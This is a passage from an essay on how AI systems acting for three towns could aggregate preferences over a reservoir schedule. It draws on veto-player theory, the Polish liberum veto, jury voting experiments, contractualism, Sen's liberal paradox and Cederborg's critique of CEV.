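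The other way is to trade in small steps. Each step leaves less to gain from the remaining ones, so the parties have less reason to bluff. For example, the towns could settle their water schedule month by month, although they could hardly agree to a dam this way.

AI systems might negotiate in seconds, which would shorten the delay but not reduce the reward for bluffing. Bluffing would be harder if the others could inspect a system's specified values, since the record would show that C really scores P at 60. If C had scored P at 15 by honest mistake, the record would also show 15, so inspection would not reveal the error. Designers also have a reason to build a system that refuses anything less than a large share of the gains, since the others must give way to a party that cannot, but if all three towns build such systems, none of them will give way.

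### More vetoes, fewer possible changes

Even when every party is honest and correct, adding vetoes makes change harder. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) compares governments by counting their *veto players*, the people or bodies who must agree to a change of policy. Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members within each one think more alike. Internal agreement makes change less likely because a divided body can more easily find a majority for some change.

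The reservoir can illustrate the effect of distance. Suppose the towns are deciding how much to change last year's spring release. The fishing town wants 20 units more, the farming town 40 more and the city 50 more. Each accepts any change that brings the release closer to its ideal than last year's was. The fishing town therefore accepts an increase of up to 40 units, the farming town up to 80 and the city up to 100. All three accept anything up to 40. A fourth town with a veto could have very different effects:

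| What the fourth town wants | What it accepts | What all four accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30 more | up to 60 more | up to 40 more |
| 5 more | up to 10 more | up to 10 more |
| 10 less | up to 20 less | no change |

Giving another party a veto never makes more changes possible, and it rules out no further changes if that party's position lies between those of the existing veto holders. This is a problem for using vetoes to catch errors, because a party different enough to notice what the others have overlooked is also more likely to block changes that would benefit the others.

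The table overstates the effect of a catastrophe veto, because Tsebelis's veto players refuse anything worse than the status quo. A town that vetoed only catastrophes would block fewer changes.

### The liberum veto

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, the *liberum veto* allowed any single deputy in the parliament, the Sejm, to end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had already passed. Władysław Siciński first used it this way in 1652, when he refused to let a session run past its time limit. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. A session in 1688 collapsed before it elected a speaker. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any laws.

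Rival nobles and foreign governments paid for some of these objections by bribing deputies, since a single deputy could break up a session. Neighbouring states liked the default, which left the Commonwealth unable to raise taxes for a larger army. In 1768 Russia pressed the Commonwealth into keeping the veto as part of its permanent laws.

The constitution of 1791, adopted by a session that decided by majority, abolished the veto. By then Russia, Prussia and Austria had annexed part of the country, and they divided up the rest in 1793 and 1795. The Commonwealth's weak monarchy and much stronger neighbours also contributed to the partitions.

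A catastrophe veto would be narrower than the Sejm's veto, because a deputy could object to a law without finding it catastrophic, and one objection also destroyed unrelated laws. The danger of bribery is more similar, since anyone who gained control of one town's AI system could block every schedule, just as a foreign government could stop the Sejm by paying one deputy.

### Unanimity when each voter knows something different

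Unanimity can also cause problems in juries, where everyone wants a correct verdict but each juror may have noticed different evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that requiring all jurors to agree before they convict can fail to protect the innocent if jurors think strategically.

Suppose a juror has weak evidence that the defendant is innocent. A vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. But if they all do, they have probably seen evidence of guilt, so the juror may decide to vote with them. When every juror reasons like this, votes to convict no longer reliably reflect the evidence.

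The same thing can happen when parties vote on a proposal. Suppose nine parties all want to pass good proposals and stop bad ones, half of all proposals are good, and each party has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. Let *α* be the probability that a party approves a proposal although its own evidence is unfavourable. In equilibrium, such a party must be indifferent between approving and refusing when the other eight have approved:

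0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*α*)⁸ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*α*)⁸.

The left side is the probability of unfavourable evidence and eight approvals if the proposal is good, and the right side is the probability of the same events if it is bad. The solution is *α* ≈ 0.77, so a party with unfavourable evidence approves anyway about three times out of four.

| Rule and behaviour | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
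|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone follows their own evidence | 4% | 0.002% |
| Unanimity, everyone votes strategically | 52% | 20% |
| Simple majority | 90% | 10% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity worse than a simple majority on both counts, and adding voters does not help. With three strategic voters, unanimity passes 14% of bad proposals. With nine, it passes 20%, and the share approaches 23% as the group grows. Under a simple majority, that share falls from 22% with three voters to 10% with nine.

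These figures apply when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If passing a bad proposal counted ten times as much, strategic voters would ignore unfavourable evidence only 35% of the time. Unanimity would then pass 0.4% of bad proposals and 14% of good ones. Requiring six approvals out of nine would pass 2.5% of the bad and 73% of the good, which is better overall at those stakes. If passing a bad proposal were much worse still, unanimity's extra protection could be worth the good proposals it blocks.

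### What people do in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this theory on groups of three or six people. Each person privately saw a ball drawn from one of two jars, and the group then voted on which jar had been used. Under unanimity, many people voted against their own evidence, as the theory predicted. But groups made the mistake equivalent to convicting an innocent person less often under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's prediction.

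*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) reports a later experiment, with 48 sessions of 18 people each at the University of Bonn. In every round, a computer picked a blue or a red jar at random and showed each person a ball from it. Groups of nine then voted, without talking, on which jar it was, and everyone earned more if the group was right. Red was the default, so choosing blue corresponds to passing a proposal.

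In the main version, a ball matched its jar's colour 70% of the time, as in the calculation above. Under unanimity, people who saw a red ball voted for blue 53% of the time, while the theory predicts 77%. Most participants also did not mix the two votes, since about 31% always blocked blue when they saw a red ball and 41% never did.

The groups therefore almost never chose blue when most of their balls were red, but they often failed to choose it when most were blue. According to simulations based on how people voted, groups with five blue balls and four red ones would have chosen blue only 4% of the time. In this experiment, unanimity stopped bad proposals, and its main drawback was that it also blocked good ones.

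### Objecting without a veto

Much of this loss arises because unanimity lets a doubtful voter only approve a proposal or block it. A third option would let the voter object without blocking it.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, analyse *majority rule with veto power*. Each voter can approve, disapprove or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority approves and nobody vetoes. They prove that this rule is Pareto superior to the unanimity rules in common use. The UN Security Council uses a version of it, whereas NATO decides by unanimity.

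The rule lets voters with weak evidence express it without deciding the outcome, so they have less reason to vote against that evidence. It also has a worse equilibrium, in which nobody uses the middle option and the rule works like unanimity. Bouton and colleagues expected people to avoid that equilibrium, and in the laboratory they did.

In another version of the experiment, the blue jar contained only 1% red balls and the red jar 30%, so a single red ball was enough reason to reject blue. The table shows how often groups named the wrong jar in the second half of each session, with the theory's prediction in brackets.

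| Rule | Evidence equally strong either way | One red ball is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with veto | 12.7% (9.9%) | 13.3% (6.3%) |
| Unanimity | 38.3% (34.0%) | 10.0% (6.3%) |
| Simple majority | 12.3% (9.9%) | 29.3% (24.2%) |

Majority rule with a veto was the only rule that did fairly well both when no single voter knew much and when one voter could know something decisive. Unanimity did badly in the first case, and simple majority did badly in the second. In the second case, the veto rule did slightly worse than unanimity, but the difference could have been chance. A particular risk of the veto rule in that case is that someone who sees a red ball may only vote for red when they should veto.

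The parties in the example could use the catastrophe threshold to decide when to veto an outcome and when only to vote against it. The rule would not prevent the faulty veto of P, since C would still score P at 15 and veto it.

### From juries to AI parties

The strategic argument is mathematical, so it applies to AI systems as well as to people if they share a goal, have independent evidence, and consider when their votes would be decisive. It fits questions of fact that concern every town, such as whether a dam will hold. It does not fit Q, because C already knows that Q is bad for C and has nothing to learn from the others' approval. Bouton and colleagues point out that when all voters know what they prefer, every rule that lets each of them block a proposal gives the same result.

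The size of the laboratory effects depends on who took part. AI systems trained to report their own evidence would behave like the honest voters in the calculation, passing few bad proposals under unanimity but also few good ones. Systems that reasoned more carefully about strategy than the students in Bonn might come closer to the theory's prediction and let more bad proposals through. Designers who want a veto to protect against catastrophe therefore have a reason to make each system judge a proposal on the system's own evidence, rather than infer from the others' approval that the proposal must be safe.

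The groups in Bonn could not talk, whereas AI parties could exchange all their evidence before they vote. In experiments by Goeree and Yariv (2011), which Bouton and colleagues discuss, communication greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule on the result. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly if they can communicate to a limited extent or if a split jury leads to a mistrial. When jurors vote honestly in this way, unanimity does better than any other rule.

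Unanimity does not guarantee good discussion. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that requiring unanimity seems to encourage discussion less well than some people had thought. Honest communication also becomes harder to sustain when voters differ enough in how much they mind each kind of mistake. The fishing town might exaggerate the danger of a flood because it could lose its hatchery, while the farming town might play the danger down because it needs the water.

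## Which objections should be allowed to block an outcome

Under the rules so far, C can veto any outcome that it scores below 20, whatever the reason for the score. C can use this power to stop a flood, but also to bluff, to act on its designers' mistakes or to interfere in how A's people live. The parties could narrow the veto by accepting only objections that rest on certain grounds, or by letting each party object only on certain matters.

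### Scanlon's test

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon based his moral theory, contractualism, on people's grounds for objecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the theory holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement".

To reject a principle, a person needs an objection of their own, such as a burden the principle would put on them. They then compare this burden with the burdens the alternatives would put on others. If every alternative would burden someone else more, a reasonable person withdraws the objection. People may object only on their own behalf, so a crowd cannot add up its small complaints to outweigh one person's larger one.

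Scanlon applies the test to general principles rather than single outcomes, but the choice between P and Q shows how it differs from a sum:

| Specified loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From choosing P instead of Q | 38 | 15 | 0 |
| From choosing Q instead of P | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Adding up the losses favours Q, because A and B together would lose 53 points under P and C would lose 50 under Q. Comparing individual losses favours P, because C's loss is the largest. It would still be the largest if a thousand more parties each stood to gain 15 points from Q.

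C's objection is weaker than a veto, though. If A scored P at 40 instead of 60, A would lose 58 points from P, more than C's 50, and C would have to accept a score of 10. The comparison also needs a common unit. If A doubled all its scores, its loss from P would be 76, which is also more than C's 50.

If R replaces Q, A's mistake makes the test fail. By the specified scores, A would lose 40 points under P and C would lose 5 under R, so A's objection to P is the strongest and R wins. But by the true scores, A would lose 60 points under R.

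However, Scanlon's test concerns what people *could* reasonably reject, whether or not anyone does, whereas a veto does nothing unless its holder uses it. A's people have good reason to reject R even though their system approves of it, and all three towns have good reason to reject S. Scanlon also suggests that trustees could speak for animals, which cannot object for themselves, and the families who fish in the marsh downstream could have a trustee too. Someone still has to notice the harm, so the test depends on the judgement of whoever decides what reasons people have.

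### Many small claims against one large one

The ban on adding up claims creates a problem in a case by the philosopher John Taurek. The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to drown. If the number of swimmers on each rock doesn't count, the fairest principle may be to toss a coin, which gives everyone an even chance.

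Suppose a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks, with five swimmers on one and a single swimmer on the other. Most people think the lifeguard should save the five. Some contractualists defend this view without adding up claims. They argue that if there were one swimmer on each rock, the two would have equal claims, but that tossing a coin when there are five on one rock treats each additional swimmer as if they weren't there. Each additional swimmer can object to this on their own behalf.

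That reply only breaks ties. The British philosopher Derek Parfit therefore devised cases in which the claims are unequal, each with one person called Blue and a large number of others:

| Case | First option | Second option | One-by-one comparison | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | Blue lives to 70, the others to 30 | Everyone lives to 35 | First | Second |
| Blue faces 100 days of pain, the others 10 | Spare Blue all 100 days | Spare each of the others 10 days | First | First |
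| Everyone faces 100 days of pain | Spare Blue all 100 days | Spare everyone 10 days | First | Second |

In the middle case, adding up everyone's gains would favour the second option once there were more than ten others. Parfit thinks most people would still help Blue because Blue would otherwise be so badly off. In the last case, Blue has just as much to gain but starts no worse off than anyone else, so Blue has no claim to priority. Parfit concludes that contractualists should let people combine their claims and should give stronger claims to those who are worse off. Some contractualists would rather accept the odd verdicts, because they fear that adding up claims would make their theory as demanding as utilitarianism.

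A catastrophe threshold fits Parfit's explanation fairly well, since it depends on how badly off a party ends up, not on how much that party loses compared with an alternative. If more than 50 days of pain counted as a catastrophe, Blue could veto the second option in the middle case. In the last case, every option leaves someone with at least 90 days, so vetoes would rule out all of them.

Scanlon's test may also rule out every principle. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that, as the world is now, every principle about aid may either require too much of the rich or do too little for the destitute, so somebody could reasonably reject each one.

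### Before or after the event

The strength of an objection to a risk depends on when people assess it. Suppose Bob benefits all his life from living in a city with cars, and then a careful driver kills him in an accident. Judged after the accident, or *ex post*, his death outweighs any inconvenience that a ban on driving would have caused anyone else. That reasoning would forbid almost every useful activity, since nearly all of them eventually kill someone. Before the accident, or *ex ante*, Bob faced a tiny risk in return for large benefits, so he could hardly object.

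Scanlon favoured the ex post view in 1998, but he and most other contractualists have since moved to the ex ante view or a mixture of the two. Two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm show why a mixture appeals. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed. Far fewer would say that a driver must not brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the delay would kill five patients on board. Under both policies one person dies so that five can live, but in the second case the driver can see who that person will be.

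The ex ante view also has trouble with a case by Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred workers are in a field with a hidden mine that will seriously injure one of them. Only Z can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Counting the pneumonia as 1 unit of harm, the claims are:

| View | Z's claim | Strongest claim of any worker |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 1 | 1% × 10 = 0.1 |
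| Ex post | 1 | 10 |

On the ex ante view Z may refuse, although someone is certain to suffer ten times as much.

The towns face the same question when they decide who counts as a party. Suppose a schedule will ruin one of a hundred farms, and nobody knows which. If each farm were a party and judged the schedule by its own risk, all of them might accept it. A single party acting for all the farms would know that one of them would be ruined, and could veto the schedule for that reason.

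### When a party has to give reasons

Scanlon counts only *generic reasons* as grounds for an objection, meaning reasons that people in general would have in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a city that removes hazardous waste and warns people to stay away. The warnings make one woman so curious that she climbs the barrier and damages her lungs. She would have been safer without the warnings, but that is not a reason to reject a policy of warning people, because people in general have reason to want control over the risks they face.

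Jeb is a harder case. He is an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with air travel, and debris from a passing plane kills him. His values are as unusual as the woman's curiosity, but he has thought them through. If others dismissed his objection as eccentric, he could fairly say they were not treating him as a rational person. A better answer may be that Jeb also benefits from a society that lets people live by their own values, even when some of their choices put others at small risk.

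Requiring a party to give reasons for its veto can expose a mistake. Suppose town C vetoes P because it believes P would flood the road to the hospital. If C has to say so, the other towns can point out that the road was moved years ago. The requirement also makes it harder to veto strategically, because a bluffing party has to give a reason that survives checking.

A party can be right without being able to explain why. An AI system trained on decades of residents' complaints might give a schedule a low score because it resembles earlier schedules that people hated, without being able to identify what was wrong with them. Requiring generic reasons would also count against a town with unusual values, which may be the only party able to catch an error the others share.

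Suppose that 60 of every 100 vetoes are sound and 40 are faulty. A review panel asks for reasons and lifts 30 of the faulty vetoes, but also 12 of the sound ones. The group gains 30 good outcomes and lets through 12 bad ones, so the review is worthwhile only if accepting a bad outcome is less than 2.5 times as bad as blocking a good one. If it were ten times as bad, the review would be worthwhile only if the panel lifted at most 2 sound vetoes.

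For catastrophes it therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to override the objection. C's veto of P would stand until somebody showed that the road had moved, even if C gave no reason for the veto.

### Gaus's eligible set

In *Précis*, a 2013 summary of his book *The Order of Public Reason*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus looks for moral rules that people who disagree deeply about what matters can each endorse for their own reasons, which others need not share. He imagines "Members of the Public", moderately idealized versions of real people who appreciate the reasons their real counterparts have. They compare rules two at a time, and each also judges which rules would be worse than having no rule on the matter. The *optimal eligible set* contains the rules that every member prefers to no rule.

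If "no rule" corresponds to the default, this amounts to a veto over anything worse than the default. By the specified scores, P and R are then eligible, but Q is not, because C scores it at 10 and the default at 30. Whether R remains eligible depends on how far the idealization goes. The idealized members for A's town will reject R if they appreciate what the hatchery means to the people there, but will accept it if they share the gap in the system's values.

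Members rank the eligible rules differently, and Gaus holds that from an impartial standpoint no rule in the set is better than another, so nobody has to find the best one. People can settle on a rule because others already follow it, and a shared rule becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose ten towns along a river each use one of two rules for sharing water. A town gets 3 points for every other town that uses the same rule, plus 5 points if that rule is its favourite. Seven towns start with the first rule. A town that prefers the second rule and uses it gets 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 points, but it would get 7 × 3 = 21 by switching. All ten towns therefore end up with the first rule, which can happen even if six of them prefer the second. In that case their total is 290 points, compared with 300 if they all used the second rule.

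Settling on a rule this way loses the towns 10 points, but it may also protect them. A search for the highest total favours outcomes with inflated scores, whereas a rule that spreads because the neighbours use it doesn't need an extreme score. Its use also builds up a record of what it does to the towns' wells. But a bad rule can spread just as easily, and a town that abandons it on its own loses the benefits of coordination. Gaus accepts that societies can get stuck with oppressive conventions. The state can move them to a better one, but it can equally move them to one that people have no reason to accept.

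Lister (2011) argues that reasonable people will disagree about which laws belong in the eligible set, because they will disagree about which moral preferences are reasonable and how to measure coercion. In the reservoir example, the towns could argue as much about who may veto a schedule as about which schedule to adopt.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Gaus's other way of dealing with disagreement is to give each person a sphere in which that person's standards decide. This is a limit on scope, but Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a very small sphere can conflict with what everyone wants. The personal matters he had in mind were modest, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly, and he thought these should be up to you even if most people would prefer something else.

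In Amartya Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

| Ranking | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
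| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude and Lewd each have the final say over their own reading. Given a choice between reading the book themselves and nobody reading it, Prude chooses nobody and Lewd chooses to read it. Lewd therefore ends up with the book, although both would rather have given it to Prude. More generally, Sen's theorem shows that no rule that handles every combination of rankings can always follow unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

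Letting each party veto any outcome it scores below a catastrophe threshold, whatever the outcome concerns, avoids this conflict. If every party scores one outcome higher than another and nobody vetoes the lower one, nobody will veto the higher one, because every party scores it even further above its threshold. But this veto also lets parties meddle in each other's choices. For example, if Prude scores Lewd's reading the book at 15, and that is below Prude's threshold, Prude can stop Lewd from reading it.

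Limiting Prude's veto to Prude's own reading stops the meddling but brings the paradox back. Suppose Prude scores reading the book at 18 and letting Lewd read it at 15. Prude can veto the first outcome but not the second, even though both Prude and Lewd prefer the first.

The main reply to Sen is that people can trade their rights. Prude could agree to read the book on condition that Lewd does not, and both would get what they prefer without anyone overriding them. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that such a deal is a contract, which needs a state to enforce it. If Lewd read the book the following week, the state would have to fine Lewd for reading it, and imprison Lewd if Lewd refused to pay.

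Errors in specifying the parties' values weaken both sides of this argument. A party with faulty values may trade away the right that protects it, just as A could pay C to drop its veto of Q. But overriding a unanimous preference is also less troubling if the parties can be wrong. All three prefer S to P, and if they are wrong, a personal right that happened to block S would protect them from their mistake. Harsanyi's theorem, which supports adding up scores, also relies on deferring to unanimous preferences.

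### Cederborg's argument about other people's preferences

Lewd and Prude only want to annoy each other. Thomas Cederborg considers people who want to do much worse things, in posts about Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes (CEV). *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg 2023) examines a version in which a delegate for each person bargains as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome.

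If bargaining starts from a random draw, a small minority that sincerely wants a hell for everyone else can claim the entire future. In Cederborg's example, the minority are fanatics who want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. To avoid risking that outcome, the heretics' delegates accept a lesser punishment, which can still be horrific. The more harm people want to inflict on others, the more they can demand. In a note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts this as more than enough reason to reject the random draw as the starting point.

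Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that other methods fail in related ways. Without the random draw, a united 51% majority that would mildly enjoy hurting the other 49% gets that outcome. Adding up everyone's scores, after rescaling them to have the same variance, gives enormous power to someone who gives the top score to one outcome and the bottom score to all the rest. With *N* outcomes, that person's favourite is about √*N* points above everything else, or a million points if there are a trillion outcomes. For someone whose scores are spread evenly, the best and worst outcomes are only about 3.5 points apart.

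Cederborg traces these failures to a common cause. The AI adopts preferences about a person, whom he calls Steve, and Steve has almost no influence over which ones it adopts. To give Steve more influence, the first post proposes that the AI ignore a preference about him unless the preference expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it. The same rule applies to everyone. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics then doesn't count, so they can't use it as a threat.

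The second post acknowledges that this departs from doing what the group wants. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to stay that way, while billions of others, who feel just as strongly, want the AI to change him. They agree on everything else. An AI that follows the group will change Dave, but one that gives him influence over preferences about himself will not. Cederborg considers such influence necessary but not sufficient for safety. A catastrophe threshold would protect Dave only if he scored the change below it, so a limit on scope can protect minor preferences that a threshold would not.

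If everyone could veto whatever they find worse than the default, Cederborg argues, no option would survive, because among billions of people someone will object to anything a powerful AI could do, including nothing. One critic suggested compensating the fanatics. If a machine can bake 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, the fanatic could take 11 and each heretic could have one. A fanatic who counts each heretic's cake as a loss of one would still gain 11 − 9 = 2. Cederborg answered that a single person who would accept nothing in exchange for leaving heretics unpunished could block every deal. Under his rule for Steve, that person's objection would not count.

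Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents its person perfectly, which excludes specification errors. Such errors make both parts of the rule less reliable. Steve's delegate might approve of a preference that harms him, as A approves of R. The exception for well-being is valuable because it lets B object on behalf of A's people when A's own system does not. But a fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul, so someone has to decide what counts as concern for his well-being.

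### Whose business is Q?

C's veto of Q protects A even though C acts only for itself. Suppose the towns agree that each alone decides about releases into its own stretch of the river. If Q is a spring release into the stretch belonging to A, the fishing town, C can no longer veto it, even though the water goes on to flood C's fields. Maximizing the sum then selects Q again, and C's veto no longer protects A from its mistake.

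The towns could define each party's sphere by who suffers the harm instead of by the subject of the decision. Saari and Petron propose a limit of this kind to resolve Sen's paradox, giving a person the final say only if the choice does not impose strong negative effects on others. A would then lose its exclusive say over the release because the release damages C.

It is hard to decide what counts as an effect. If Prude's disgust at Lewd's reading counts, Prude can again meddle in what Lewd reads. One possible test is whether the harm would occur even if the objector never found out about it. C's fields would flood whether or not anyone in C's town knew why, but Prude would not be disturbed by a book that Lewd read in secret. This test would also exclude B's concern for A's people, unless the towns added an exception like Cederborg's.

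| Objection | No limit on scope | Limit by subject | Limit to harm suffered by the objector | The same, with an exception for others' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C vetoes Q, which floods C's fields | stands | fails | stands | stands |
| B vetoes R to protect A's people | stands | fails | fails | stands |
| Prude vetoes Lewd's reading out of disgust | stands | fails | fails | fails |
| C vetoes P because it wrongly expects a flooded road in C's town | stands | depends on where the water goes | stands | stands |

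In the last row, C's veto rests on a mistake about its own affairs, and limiting vetoes to harm suffered by the objector would not remove it. To lift the veto, the other towns would have to ask C for its reasons and check whether the road is still there.
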